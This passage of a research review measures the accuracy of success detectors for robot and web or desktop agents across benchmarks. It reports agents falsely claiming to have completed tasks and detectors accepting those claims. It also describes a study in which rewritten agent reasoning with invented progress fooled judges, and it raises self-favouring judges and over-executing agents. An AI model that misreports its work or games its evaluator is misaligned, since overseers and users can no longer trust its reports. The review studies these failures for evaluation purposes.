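RoboJev was less accurate on set-ups outside its robot training data. Chen tested the detector on 268 attempts with the SO-101, a low-cost robot arm, and measured a balanced accuracy of 95.2%. RoboJev hadn't trained on these recordings, but it had trained on others from the same physical environment and on six of the eight tasks. It scored 92.5% on the two new tasks. On 459 attempts from eight new combinations of laboratory, robot and camera set-up, it scored 78.2%, close to Gemini's average on FailBench.

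RoboJev's base model, JEV-27B-VL, wasn't fine-tuned on the SO-101 data, but it also does worse on the unfamiliar set-ups, falling from 88.1% to 79.4% on the same frames. About half of RoboJev's 17-point drop therefore probably comes from harder attempts rather than distribution shift. The other half is an advantage on the SO-101 that didn't carry over to other set-ups.

This trade-off is clearer in an earlier, smaller version of RoboJev. Chen scaled the changes that fine-tuning made to the model, from a quarter of their strength to full strength. The table gives balanced accuracy in percent.

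| Strength of fine-tuning | SO-101 | Unfamiliar laboratories and robots |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 84.0 | 72.6 |
| 50% | 86.8 | 69.0 |
| 75% | 89.3 | 64.1 |
| 100% | 89.1 | 61.4 |

Raising the setting from 25% to 100% gained five points on the SO-101 but lost eleven elsewhere. A team that tested only on its own robot would have chosen one of the two strongest settings and missed the loss.

The final, 27-billion-parameter RoboJev avoids most of this loss. Its training on research datasets penalizes answers that move away from the base model's. On the unfamiliar set-ups, a version without the penalty reached an AUC of 0.847, compared with 0.890 for the released version and 0.900 for the base model. Chen trained each version only once, so some of the difference between the two RoboJev versions may be due to chance.

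RoboJev's probabilities were also less reliable on the unfamiliar set-ups. They differed from the observed success rates by an average of 14.8 percentage points, compared with 3.2 on the SO-101, and were often too low. A threshold of 0.5 then rejects too many successes, even if the detector still ranks attempts well.

This problem is worse for Robometer. In the same test, its AUC was 0.818, but its balanced accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 was only 59.8%. Users could recover some of the lost accuracy by labelling a few attempts on their own robot and using them to choose a new threshold.

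#### An early warning from 2024

Luo (2024) found similar problems in a much smaller study, *Vision-Language Models for Robot Success Detection*, which fine-tuned MiniGPT-4, an open VLM, to judge whether a robot had swept a cloth to one side of a table. The results table shows how performance depended on the training data.

| Recorded attempts used for training | Balanced accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate |
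|---|---|---|---|
| 25 from the test robot | 95% | 2% | 8% |
| 400 from Bridge, a dataset from another robot | 52% | 2% | 94% |
| Both | 90% | 3% | 17% |

The detector trained only on Bridge rejected almost everything on the new robot. A detector trained on both the Bridge data and the 25 local attempts did worse than one trained on the local attempts alone. When Luo altered the test images, for example by rotating them or changing the brightness, the locally trained detector's accuracy fell from 95% to 75%, and it rejected about half the successes. Rewording the instruction in eight ways lowered its accuracy by only one point.

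These tests were easier than judging real failures because Luo used the last three images of each demonstration as successes and earlier images as failures. The detector only had to distinguish a finished task from an unfinished one. On this easier test, five recorded attempts from the test robot were enough for a balanced accuracy of 92%.

### Do newer models do better?

Navasardyan and colleagues didn't test the strongest models of late 2026, but Chen included several. The table gives balanced accuracy in percent.

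| Detector | Input | SO-101 | Unfamiliar laboratories and robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJev | 10 frames plus extra views | 95.2 | 78.2 |
| JEV-27B-VL | 10 frames plus extra views | 88.1 | 79.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4 frames | 93.3 | 77.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 frames | 92.8 | 79.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 frames | 91.9 | 73.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4 frames | 92.5 | 74.4 |

The general models were given fewer frames, so their scores may underestimate what they can do. On the two SO-101 tasks that RoboJev hadn't trained on, Astra and Sol both beat it, each scoring 96.3%. For a new task, a strong general model may therefore be at least as good as a specialist.

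The SO-101 attempts come from ArmnetBench, which is also one of FailBench's sources. On FailBench's sample of ArmnetBench, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.71 and Gemma 0.78, compared with 92% to 93% for the newer models on Chen's test. Some of that gap is probably real progress, but Chen's test may also be easier. It includes seven policies, and the weaker ones may fail in more obvious ways, whereas FailBench kept only attempts by the policy with the highest success rate.

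All the detectors in the table did worse on the unfamiliar set-ups, and none scored above 80%. This suggests that newer general models still have trouble with some combinations of robot, camera and task, although four frames may have been too few.

Chen also collected 200 clips that hobbyists and researchers had shared publicly. One person labelled them and found the outcome unclear in 65. On the other 135, RoboJev was right 93.3% of the time, and the four general models scored between 92.6% and 94.1%. These scores leave out the unclear clips, about a third of the collection, which a detector might also have to judge in practice.

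In their survey of robotic reward models, Liang and colleagues tested 27 detectors and progress estimators on 1,117 videos of real robots doing 52 tasks, labelled as full, partial or no completion. The strongest models were good at comparing whole attempts. GPT-6.1 Sol gave its highest final score to the most complete attempt in at least three-quarters of cases, compared with under half for a random choice. Its rank correlation with the labels was 0.70, versus 0.47 for Robometer and 0.31 for the smaller RoboReward model.

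TOPReward had an AUC of 0.94 on its developers' recordings but did poorly in the survey. With the same Qwen3-VL model, its rank correlation there was only 0.08, and it picked the most complete attempt less often than chance. Distribution shift may not be the only reason, because the survey appears to use the method's basic score without the steps its developers added for success detection.

Liang and colleagues also looked at how scores change during an attempt. General VLMs often noticed when the robot dropped an object, but they rarely lowered the score when it put the object in the wrong place. A neat placement looks like progress unless the model checks it against the instruction. This finding, based on labelled events, matches Navasardyan and colleagues' impression that detectors miss objects released in the wrong place.

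Nearly every model was also worse at judging whether the robot was gaining or losing progress when the camera's view hid part of the evidence. Claude Opus 5.5's score, which combines precision and recall for gains and losses, fell from 0.62 to 0.56, while the score of RynnValue, a specialised 8-billion-parameter model, fell from 0.57 to 0.44. None of the models had a way to report that the view was insufficient. Models that compared two images at a time mostly continued to report progress even when no task evidence was visible. Extra cameras helped models with a separate input for each view, but did not help a model that received all the views tiled into a single image.

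Several detectors can fail on the same task when success is barely visible. In the "hit the enter key" task from *D&amp;A* (2026), the only sign of success is a slight change on a computer screen. Robometer gave a success and a similar-looking failure nearly the same score, while TOPReward and a plain VLM scored both highly. This is one example from a benchmark of only 54 attempts, so it doesn't show how common the error is.

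Judging a finished task may transfer better than tracking its progress. *RoboValue* (2026) tests models on unfamiliar robots and environments without further training. On new robots, the models mostly kept their strengths, but the three best at recognising success got worse at tracking progress when this required remembering earlier steps.

### Judging video of attempts that never happened

Some researchers now apply detectors to generated video. In *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) trained a world model, here a video model that predicts what the camera would show if a robot took given actions. A policy acts inside the generated video, and GPT-4o judges whether the policy succeeded. Researchers can then estimate the policy's success rate without running a robot.

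In a first check on real recordings from the RT-1 dataset, GPT-4o recognised 81% of the successes and rarely passed a failure. Navasardyan and colleagues give its balanced accuracy there as 0.89, which is 20 points above its average on FailBench. Because the video was blurry, the prompt instructed GPT-4o to ignore which object the robot had handled if that was hard to see. This made the task easier, since putting the wrong item in the basket could count as a success.

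The check on real video couldn't measure the accuracy of the generated video. Quevedo and colleagues tested the whole system against a conventional simulator, which provided the true success rates. For a policy whose attempts had helped train the world model, the estimates were too low: 56% instead of 72% on one group of tasks, and 16% instead of 47% on another. When they added random noise to the policy's actions, the estimates became much too high. One noisy policy succeeded 9% of the time in the simulator and 50% in the generated video.

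Quevedo and colleagues suspect that the world model generates videos of false successes when given unfamiliar actions. GPT-4o could then correctly judge that a video shows success even though the real robot would have failed. Improving the detector wouldn't fix that, and it is hard to tell from the final success rates alone how much of the error comes from the world model and how much from the detector.

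The system still ranked the noisy policies correctly. A later version of the work, *WorldGym*, reports a high correlation between success rates in generated video and on real robots. This correlation is useful for choosing between policies, but the estimated rates can still be wrong. The judge in *OSCAR* was also checked on real clips before scoring generated video. It tends to reject real successes, which would lower the estimates even if every generated frame were accurate.

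## How accurate are web and computer-use detectors, and does it hold on new sites and agents?

Published results for web and computer-use detectors range from little better than guessing to above 90% agreement with people. Much of that spread comes from differences between the tests in how often the agent succeeds, how subtle its failures are, and who labelled the attempts.

### AgentRewardBench

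*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) contains 1,302 attempts by four models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5-VL) at 351 tasks from five web benchmarks. Most tasks run on self-hosted sites such as a shop and a forum, while others use office software and a few use the live web. Six experts labelled the attempts from the screenshots, actions and agent's reasoning, and could open the website if these weren't enough. A second annotator relabelled one agent's WebArena attempts and agreed with the first on 89.3% of them.

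None of the 12 detectors reached a precision of 70%. The best, GPT-4o given the text of the final page, had a precision of 69.8% and recognised 83.1% of the successes. Lù and colleagues conclude that such detectors are too unreliable for choosing training examples or measuring what agents can do.

The 70% ceiling on precision is partly due to the low success rate of early 2025 agents, because precision depends on how often agents succeed and only about 27% of these attempts did. At that rate, the best detector's figures imply a false positive rate of about 14%, which makes it similar to the first section's example of a detector that gets 85% of each class right. If agents succeeded half the time and the best detector's error rates stayed the same, its precision would be about 86%.

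The benchmarks' own executable checks had higher precision, 83.8%, but recognised only 55.9% of successes. In one WebArena task, the check required the exact answer "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence that contained it. The table gives the WebArena success rates, in percent, as measured by each method.

| Agent | Experts | GPT-4o as detector | Executable checks |
|---|---|---|---|
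| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1 | 64.1 | 30.8 |
| GPT-4o | 42.3 | 50.0 | 25.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3 | 52.6 | 29.5 |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4 | 27.6 | 18.4 |

The checks underestimate every agent and wrongly rank Qwen above GPT-4o, which Lù and colleagues criticise. Their detector makes the same mistake, although by less than three points. It overrates Qwen by 19 points and GPT-4o by only 8, so there is no sign here of a model favouring its own attempts.

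These results also cast doubt on the accuracy figures from Pan and colleagues, who used WebArena's checks as the reference, because some of the false positives they counted were probably real successes. Other checks, such as the desktop programs from Wei and colleagues, are much more accurate. In *ScaleCUA* (2026), automatically generated checks agreed with expert reviewers on 82.5% of 160 attempts, so the quality of a check depends a lot on who or what wrote it.

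### Why detectors get it wrong

Lù and colleagues examined a GPT-4o detector's errors and found that it often accepted the agent's false claims. In one task, the user wanted the product in the second row and second column. The agent opened the second product in the first row and wrote that it was the right one, and the detector repeated the claim. In another, the agent failed several times to apply a search filter, then stated that it had succeeded, and the detector marked the attempt as successful.

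The detector made other errors because it missed part of the instruction. For example, a user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent put the right cereal in the cart and stopped, but the detector described this as a purchase.

A test with GPT-4o mini shows that a detector can depend heavily on the agent's account of its attempt. With the final screenshot, the model's precision was 64.5% and it recognised 78.3% of successes. With only the agent's reasoning and actions, and no screenshot or page text, the figures were 60.7% and 73.9%.

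An agent's written reasoning can easily mislead detectors. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) reports that rewriting only the reasoning, with the same actions and screenshots, raised false positive rates by up to 90% across 800 web attempts. Inventing signs of progress misled detectors more effectively than changing the style of the reasoning.

Newer models also tend to pass failed attempts in which the agent declared the task complete. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models on 1,019 attempts on websites, phones, Ubuntu and Windows, and found that the models shared this tendency and made this error far more often than they rejected successful attempts.

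Detectors also make errors for reasons other than trusting the agent. *CUARewardBench*, a set of 272 desktop attempts with human labels, includes an analysis of 53 errors by the open model GLM-4.5V. About 36% were faulty reasoning about evidence the model had read correctly, and 30% were misread screenshots. Another 15% came from not knowing the software. For example, an agent asked to enlarge the on-screen text magnified the whole screen instead, and the detector didn't know that Ubuntu has separate settings for these. The evidence was missing from the screenshots in only one case, so most of these errors were avoidable without inspecting the machine.

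### The Universal Verifier's scores

Rosset and colleagues tested their Universal Verifier, which collects separate evidence for each requirement of a task, on their own benchmark, CUAVerifierBench. All the attempts in the benchmark come from one agent, Fara-7B, a small Microsoft model. In-house experts labelled 140 attempts at tasks from WebTailBench. Annotators from an outside company, Browserbase, labelled 106 attempts at tasks from Online-Mind2Web, which uses live websites.

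The table compares the Universal Verifier with WebJudge and the WebVoyager detector on outcome labels. FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates.

| Detector and model | Kappa, in-house | FPR | FNR | Kappa, Browserbase | FPR | FNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
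| WebJudge, o4-mini | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.08 | 0.31 |

The Universal Verifier has the highest kappa and the lowest false positive rate on both sets, but it rejects about a third of real successes. Its in-house score is probably too high, because Rosset and colleagues used agreement on that set to guide the design. The Browserbase set is a fairer test of new tasks, though it uses the same agent.

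The detector's precision on Browserbase is little more than 60%, even though its false positive rate is only 8%. The accuracy figures imply that only about 17 of the 106 attempts succeeded, so the detector passes about 12 successes and 7 failures. On the in-house set, where over half the attempts succeeded, nearly all the attempts it passes are successes. The false negative rate of 31% on Browserbase is very uncertain because it amounts to only about five of the 17 successes.

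#### Swapping in a stronger model

The rows with GPT-5.2 show whether WebJudge and the WebVoyager detector catch up with the Universal Verifier when they use the same model. On the in-house set, the stronger model cut the WebVoyager detector's false positive rate from 45% to 10% but raised its false negative rate from 24% to 44%. WebJudge's error rates moved in the same directions, and its kappa fell. Much of the stronger model's effect was to make the detectors stricter, so they accepted fewer failed runs but rejected more successful ones.

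The WebVoyager detector gained more from the swap on the Browserbase set, where its balanced accuracy rose from 0.64 to 0.77, not far below the Universal Verifier's 0.81. The gap in kappa is much larger (0.36 against 0.58) because successes are rare in that set, so extra false positives lower kappa sharply.

Rosset and colleagues conclude that the Universal Verifier's advantage comes from its design, not the model it runs on, and another of their tests mostly supports this. With GPT-4o, it reached a kappa of 0.53 on the in-house set, compared with 0.31 for the WebVoyager detector using the same model. But its false positive rate was 36%, so the near-zero rate needs both the design and the right model. Newer models don't always lower the rate, which was 17% with GPT-5.1, zero with GPT-5.2 and 7% with GPT-5.4.

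### How far can the human labels be trusted?

The Browserbase annotators labelled each attempt twice. They first judged it without seeing the detector's output, then read the detector's verdict and reasoning and said whether they agreed. The Browserbase scores in the table use the second set of labels.

| Labels | Kappa | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reading the detector's reasoning | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
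| After reading it | 0.63 | 0.04 | 0.35 |

These figures come from the single run that the annotators saw, so the second row differs slightly from the three-run average given earlier. The Universal Verifier missed 62% of the successes in the independent labels.

The annotators changed 34 individual outcome judgements, about one in six. Of these changes, 31 were from success to failure to match the detector, and one disagreed with the detector. As a result, the share of attempts counted as successes fell from roughly 28% to 16%.

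Many of these changes were clearly corrections. One annotator had passed an agent that set all the right filters in a search for the cheapest certified used Porsche 911, but the detector flagged a cheaper car still visible in the results. The same annotator had accepted a list of services at UPS pick-up points because it sounded plausible, then found that no screenshot showed those services.

But people who read a detailed argument for a verdict may also accept it when it is wrong, an effect known as anchoring. Both explanations predict the same pattern of changes, so the data can't separate them. Giving some annotators an equally detailed argument for the opposite verdict would help, but the study didn't do this. Anchoring would also put WebJudge and the WebVoyager detector at a disadvantage, since the annotators never read their reasoning.

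The annotators' agreement with each other suggests how high a detector could reasonably score. Their kappa was 0.57 before they saw the detector's output and 0.53 afterwards. (Raw agreement rose from 79.6% to 82.5%, but kappa fell because there were fewer successes, which makes agreement by chance more likely.) On the labels they gave before seeing the output, the detector's kappa with the annotators was 0.39, compared with 0.57 between annotators. Rosset and colleagues say that their detector agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other, but that is true only of the labels people gave after reading its reasoning.

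Labels from expert teams can be just as debatable. Rosset and colleagues had an expert re-examine 30 attempts that AgentRewardBench labels as successes, and the expert rejected 8. In one of those, the task asked for the item whose image is a desktop screenshot, but the agent opened one with a phone screenshot. With only 30 attempts, the true rejection rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 46%. The expert didn't re-examine any failures, so the check could only lower the number of successes.

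Some of these disputes are about definitions. Sun and colleagues count a correct answer as a failure if the agent didn't obtain or verify it in the environment, but someone who only wanted the answer might count it as a success. Three annotators labelled each attempt, and two senior reviewers settled cases where the annotators were split. That should remove careless errors, but it can't make everyone agree on what counts as success.

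### What happens to benchmark scores

If a benchmark uses a learned detector to score agents, the published results include the detector's errors. Rosset and colleagues rescored attempts from three web benchmarks. The table gives the success rate in percent.

| Benchmark | Agent | Benchmark's own detector | Universal Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | Fara-7B | 74.6 | 37.9 |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5 | 90.6 | 71.0 |
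| Online-Mind2Web | Fara-7B | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Online-Mind2Web | GPT-5 | 62.0 | 48.6 |
| WebTailBench | Fara-7B | 39.6 | 23.2 |
| WebTailBench | GPT-5 | 62.5 | 39.9 |

Fara-7B's score on WebVoyager falls by half. GPT-5 stays ahead on every benchmark, but its lead on WebVoyager doubles from 16 to 33 points.

The lower scores aren't the truth either, because the Universal Verifier is also a model and misses many successes. If its error rates are known, the true success rate can be estimated as

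b ≈ (observed rate − FPR) / (1 − FNR − FPR)

For Fara-7B on WebVoyager, correcting the 37.9% success rate with the Browserbase error rates gives (0.379 − 0.08) / 0.61, or about 49%. The in-house error rates give 55%. Both estimates are well above 37.9% but well below the 74.6% from the benchmark's own detector, so that detector is probably much too lenient with this agent.

The same calculation for GPT-5 gives a success rate above 100%. A detector that passes 69% of successes and 8% of failures can pass at most 69% of any set of attempts, but the Universal Verifier passed 71% of GPT-5's. Sampling error could explain some of this, but the result suggests that the error rates measured on Fara-7B don't apply to GPT-5 on WebVoyager. The verifier may well pass a larger share of a stronger agent's successes, perhaps because that agent leaves clearer evidence or makes fewer small mistakes.

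### Long attempts and near misses

*CUARewardBench* only includes attempts of fewer than 25 steps, but desktop tasks can take over a hundred. For *AgentHorizon*, Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) recorded people doing such tasks on Windows, Linux and macOS, with a median of 121 steps.

People recorded the tasks in pairs whose instructions differ in one important requirement, so each recording is a success for its own instruction and a failure for the other. For example, one instruction asks for a logo with a triangle, and the recording made for the other instruction shows someone drawing, recolouring and exporting a logo with a pentagon. After review, the benchmark had 523 successes and 850 failures.

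Lù and colleagues put 528 of these in a hard set, chosen because three open models often misjudged them, and 683 in a simple set. They gave some detectors the whole recording in one prompt and gave others tools to open screenshots and search the log. The table gives percentages.

| Detector | Hard set, balanced accuracy | Successes accepted | Failures rejected | Simple set, balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
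| GPT-5.5, tools | 80.9 | 71.8 | 90.0 | 92.6 |
| GPT-5.5, one prompt | 68.6 | 56.4 | 80.7 | 84.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, tools | 77.7 | 65.6 | 89.7 | 86.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, tools | 76.0 | 76.7 | 75.4 | 94.6 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B, tools | 70.4 | 75.3 | 65.4 | 93.6 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B, one prompt | 77.6 | 93.8 | 61.5 | 96.0 |

Tools raised GPT-5.5's score by 12 points and lowered Qwen's by 7. They probably help only when the model can identify what to check. On the hard set, Qwen with one prompt and Gemini with tools have almost the same balanced accuracy, but Qwen marks 38% of the failures as successes, compared with 10% for Gemini.

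The detectors make errors on these recordings because they miss details. The recordings contain screenshots and actions but no agent reasoning, so the errors can't come from trusting an agent's account. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, marked a 195-step recording as successful even though the person had also published changelog text that the instruction hadn't asked for.

Models do worse on the hardest attempts in OSReward. On a subset of 284, drawn mostly from attempts that the annotators had disagreed about, the best model scored below 70% and the average was 52%. Some of this drop must come from unclear cases, where even the final label is uncertain.

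#### Judging every step

*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides 305 desktop tasks into 2,814 subgoals that the agent has to complete in order. People labelled one attempt per task, and the attempts averaged 55 steps. For each step, they recorded which subgoal the agent was working on, whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress, and whether it completed the subgoal.

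The table compares the best detector, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting, with a second person. The measure is macro-F1, which combines precision and recall and gives "yes" and "no" labels equal weight. A label counts only if the ones before it were right.

| Label | GPT-5.6 Sol | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal | 97.0 | 98.4 |
| Feasible | 61.9 | 91.6 |
| Progress | 74.7 | 94.1 |
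| Completed | 94.3 | 97.6 |

The detector, Sol, is nearly as good as a person at detecting that a subgoal is done, but much worse at detecting that it can't be done. People marked 15.3% of steps as attempts at something infeasible, such as choosing a menu option that doesn't exist, while Sol marked 5.1%. Turning off Sol's reasoning raised this to 9.7%.

Over a whole attempt, Sol got the final status of 94.1% of subgoals right, compared with 95.6% for a second person. Wang and colleagues consider this good enough to rank agents by the share of tasks in which an agent completes every feasible subgoal. But an average task has about nine subgoals, so if errors were independent, Sol would get all of them right in about 57% of tasks, and a person in about 66%. Errors probably cluster in difficult tasks, which would make the real figures higher.

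Sol then scored 14 models, including itself, on new, unlabelled attempts. It ranked four Claude models above itself, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that it doesn't favour its own work. But the top three models by share of subgoals completed are all from the GPT-5.6 family. They may really be the best on that measure, but only human labels on those attempts could rule out favouritism.

A long attempt can also be too large to process in one request. It can include hundreds of screenshots, about 500 megabytes in total. Only the GPT-5.6 models accepted requests that large, while the Claude, Gemini and open models returned errors.

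### New websites and applications

A prompted detector isn't trained on labelled attempts, but its developers choose its rules using particular tasks. The Universal Verifier's kappa fell from 0.64 on the set used to design it to 0.58 on new tasks, or to 0.39 with labels from people who hadn't seen its output. The tasks, websites and annotators all changed at once, so the drop doesn't measure transfer alone.

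Results vary between kinds of website. In AgentRewardBench, the best detector's precision was 94.6% on basic tasks in office software and 63.0% on longer tasks in the same software. Agents succeed less often on the longer tasks, which lowers precision even if the detector judges both equally well.

The clearest evidence on unfamiliar applications comes from *SEAgent*'s detector, which was fine-tuned on 860 attempts at 43 tasks in the Chrome browser. *CUARewardBench* compares the detector with its base model, Qwen2.5-VL 7B, using the same prompt. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

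| | Chrome, correct verdicts | Other software, correct verdicts | Chrome, successes recognised | Other software, successes recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 21 of 30 | 141 of 242 | 12 of 16 | 58 of 123 |
| Fine-tuned on Chrome | 21 of 30 | 128 of 242 | 8 of 16 | 20 of 123 |

The two detectors perform equally well on Chrome tasks, but in other software the fine-tuned detector wrongly rejects five out of six successful attempts. Fine-tuned robot detectors similarly lost accuracy on unfamiliar robots.

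Broader training data may help. Sun and colleagues trained two open detectors on about 100,000 judgements from many platforms and agents, and report that the detectors were also less lenient on benchmarks they hadn't seen. But VeriCUA's training on desktop tasks hardly helped on websites.

Letting a detector abstain can make its verdicts more reliable. The best single detector in *CUARewardBench* had a precision of 82.9%. Requiring three detectors, built from two models and two prompts, to agree raised precision to 89.8%, and 93.3% of the "failure" verdicts were correct. But it also left about a third of the attempts without a verdict, and those are likely to be the difficult ones.

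### Stronger agents

There is less evidence on whether a stronger agent's failures are harder to spot. Cui and colleagues found little difference in detector accuracy between a strong agent's attempts and a weak agent's.

The rescored benchmarks seem to show a much bigger effect. On Online-Mind2Web, WebJudge passed 23% of the Fara-7B attempts that the Universal Verifier rejected, and 49% of GPT-5's. GPT-5's failures may be more convincing, but GPT-5 also succeeds more often, so a larger share of its rejected attempts are probably real successes that the Universal Verifier missed. At the Browserbase error rates, missed successes would make up about 40% of GPT-5's rejected attempts and 5% of Fara-7B's. That would explain most of the increase, although those error rates may not apply to GPT-5.

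The AgentHorizon recordings may be the best available stand-in for a very capable agent's failures, since they show competent work that breaks one requirement. On the hard set, GPT-5.5 with tools still accepted 10% of the failures and rejected 28% of the successes. But people who misread an instruction may not fail in the same ways as an agent, and an agent would also claim that it had completed the task.

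## Can a detector tell an agent when to stop or try again?

Most of the accuracy figures so far come from finished recordings. An agent that consults a detector while it works needs more from it, because each verdict changes what the agent does next. Three jobs are easy to confuse:

- **Judging a finished attempt.** The detector sees the whole recording and gives one verdict.
- **Spotting completion.** The agent is still acting, and the detector has to notice the moment when the task is done, using only what has happened so far.
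- **Deciding whether to retry.** After a "failure" verdict, the agent can try again. Whether it should also depends on how likely another attempt is to work and what it might damage.

A detector can judge recordings well but control an agent badly. Sano and Itoga (2026) explain in *Completion at the Boundary (CaB)* that this can happen with instructions of the form "do A, then B" because switching to B changes the agent's actions, and therefore everything the camera records afterwards. They test their detector on fixed recordings and again while it controls an agent in the video game Minecraft. They count a switch as premature if it comes more than 20 steps (one second) before A is complete, and as an overrun if it comes more than 20 steps after.

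Software agents can stop before a task is finished or continue after it is done. *Are We There Yet?* (2026), a study of desktop agents for blind users, describes an agent that was asked to save a Word file as a PDF but never clicked the final Save button after choosing the format. Another agent created the Excel sheet it was asked for, didn't recognise that it was done, and kept adding sheets. Of 2,148 attempts that completed only part of the task, 19.1% involved stopping too early, continuing to no effect or repeating an action.

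Over-execution means continuing to act after the task is complete, and it can undo the result. In *Atomic-to-Compositional Generalization for Mobile Agents with A New Benchmark and Scheduling System* (2025), an agent told to turn on Bluetooth keeps pressing the switch, turning Bluetooth on and off. Over-execution can also cost money. Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, describe an agent on a copy of the freelance marketplace Fiverr that sometimes placed the correct order, failed to detect that it had, and placed a second one.

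### Checking again and again

The simplest way to spot completion is polling: a program shows the detector the latest frames every few seconds and stops the agent at the first "success". As with an episode judged clip by clip, the chance of a false positive grows with the number of checks. If the false positive rate per check is f, the program makes n checks before completion, and the errors are independent, then

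P(false stop) = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

| False positive rate per check | 5 checks | 20 checks | 100 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 99% |
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 10% |

A false positive rate of 5% would be excellent for most of the detectors described so far, but with 20 checks it stops 64% of runs too early. Missed completions matter much less under the same assumptions. A detector that recognises 80% of completed states needs 1.25 checks on average to notice that the task is done.

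Requiring two "success" verdicts in a row lowers the 64% to about 4.4%, but raises the average wait after completion from 1.25 checks to 2.8. *HiSTEVE 1.0* (2026), a system for playing open-world games, uses this rule. There, the two verdicts only return control to a supervising program, which checks the result separately. Sano and Itoga instead add up the evidence over a short window, which also reduces the effect of a single spike.

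Real errors are rarely independent, because consecutive frames look almost the same. If a bad camera angle makes a half-inserted peg look fully inserted, it will probably look that way at the next check too. In the extreme case, where the detector is wrong at every check in 5% of runs and never wrong in the others, the chance of a false stop is 5% however often the program checks, and requiring a second verdict doesn't lower it. Most detectors probably fall in between, so 64% is too high and 4.4% too low. Correlation also makes missed completions worse, since a detector that misses the finished state once may keep missing it while the agent continues to act.

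A program can also check less often. *Make Your VLA More Robust Without More Data By Interleaving Motion Planning* (2026) describes a robot that calls its detector only when the arm and gripper readings suggest that it has grasped or released something. Raising the threshold also helps, up to a point. The robot policy in *SeqVLA* (2025) rarely stopped when its stopping rule was too strict, and often stopped early when the rule was too loose.

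### When a false stop is cheap

How much a false stop matters depends on what happens next. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (Hu, Shridhar and colleagues, 2026) studied robots controlled by two models. A VLM planner issues short commands such as "put the banana in the bowl". A vision-language-action model (VLA), a policy that turns images and a command into movements, carries them out. The paper compared three rules for returning control to the planner. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over five simulated tasks of each kind with 200 trials per task.

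| Rule for returning control | Short tasks | Long tasks | Tasks with indirect instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed timer (8 seconds) | 75.8 | 52.4 | 72.6 |
| Duration predicted by the planner | 72.2 | 43.5 | 72.3 |
| Success detector | 74.7 | 57.4 | 80.9 |

The detector beat the timer by five points on long tasks and by eight on tasks with indirect instructions, such as "put the sourest fruit in the bowl". It made no real difference on short tasks. But this detector also used simulator data on which objects were touching, so the gains would probably be smaller with cameras alone.

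Hu and colleagues then corrupted the verdicts at random. Adding false positives or false negatives with a probability of 10% did no harm. At 30% and 50%, false positives reduced success steeply and false negatives reduced it moderately. The 10% result is compatible with the polling calculation because a false stop here only makes the planner look at the scene again, and it can repeat the command. An agent that closes the session or reports success to the user cannot retry in this way. Hu and colleagues also warn that real false negatives could do more harm, because their random errors were independent from one check to the next.

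### Stopping at the right object

Object-goal navigation is a good test of the stopping decision because the episode ends as soon as the agent stops. The agent has to find an object, such as a bed, in an unfamiliar simulated home and stop near it. *CLOSER* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined the failures of VLFM, an existing navigation system, which failed in 36.4% of episodes. In 19.4% of episodes it stopped at the wrong object, such as a sofa that looked like a bed from a distance, and in 13.8% it saw a correct object but rejected or abandoned it.

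They tried several ways of checking an object before stopping. The table gives percentages of all episodes.

| Check before stopping | Stopped at wrong object | Rejected a correct object | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLFM's own rule | 19.4 | 13.8 | 63.6 |
| Yes or no, GPT-4o mini | 11.2 | 12.1 | 64.9 |
| Yes or no, local model | 13.6 | 14.2 | 64.4 |
| Yes, no or uncertain | 8.7 | 15.1 | 65.3 |
| Yes, no or uncertain, then move closer | 6.4 | 9.3 | 66.1 |

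The full method trains a VLM to answer "uncertain" when the object is too small, too far away or partly hidden. The agent then moves closer and collects more views until it can decide. Without that movement, the "uncertain" option reduced false stops but increased wrong rejections.

Moving closer cut the two stopping errors from 33.2% of episodes to 15.7%, but success rose by only 2.5 points. An agent that correctly rejects the sofa still has to find a bed. Many of the episodes that avoided a stopping error ended in a collision or ran out of steps instead, and failures from such other causes rose from 3.2% of episodes to 18.2%. The number of failures that end in a bad stop can therefore greatly overstate how much a better detector would help.

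In *StopWatch*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026) found the opposite error in a navigation policy they had trained on demonstrations. The policy came within 25 centimetres of the goal in 76% of episodes with unfamiliar kinds of object, but succeeded in only 52%, mostly because it walked past the goal without stopping. When they gave the same policy correct text about which objects were in view and how far away the goal was, it succeeded in 89%. This is an upper limit, since no detector supplies perfect information at every step.

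In the working system, a separate model predicts that text from the camera images. On a corrected version of the benchmark, this raised success on unfamiliar objects from 63.6% to 69.6%. When a single model both generated the text and chose the actions, success fell to 50.7%. This comparison favours a separate detector, at least with this training method.

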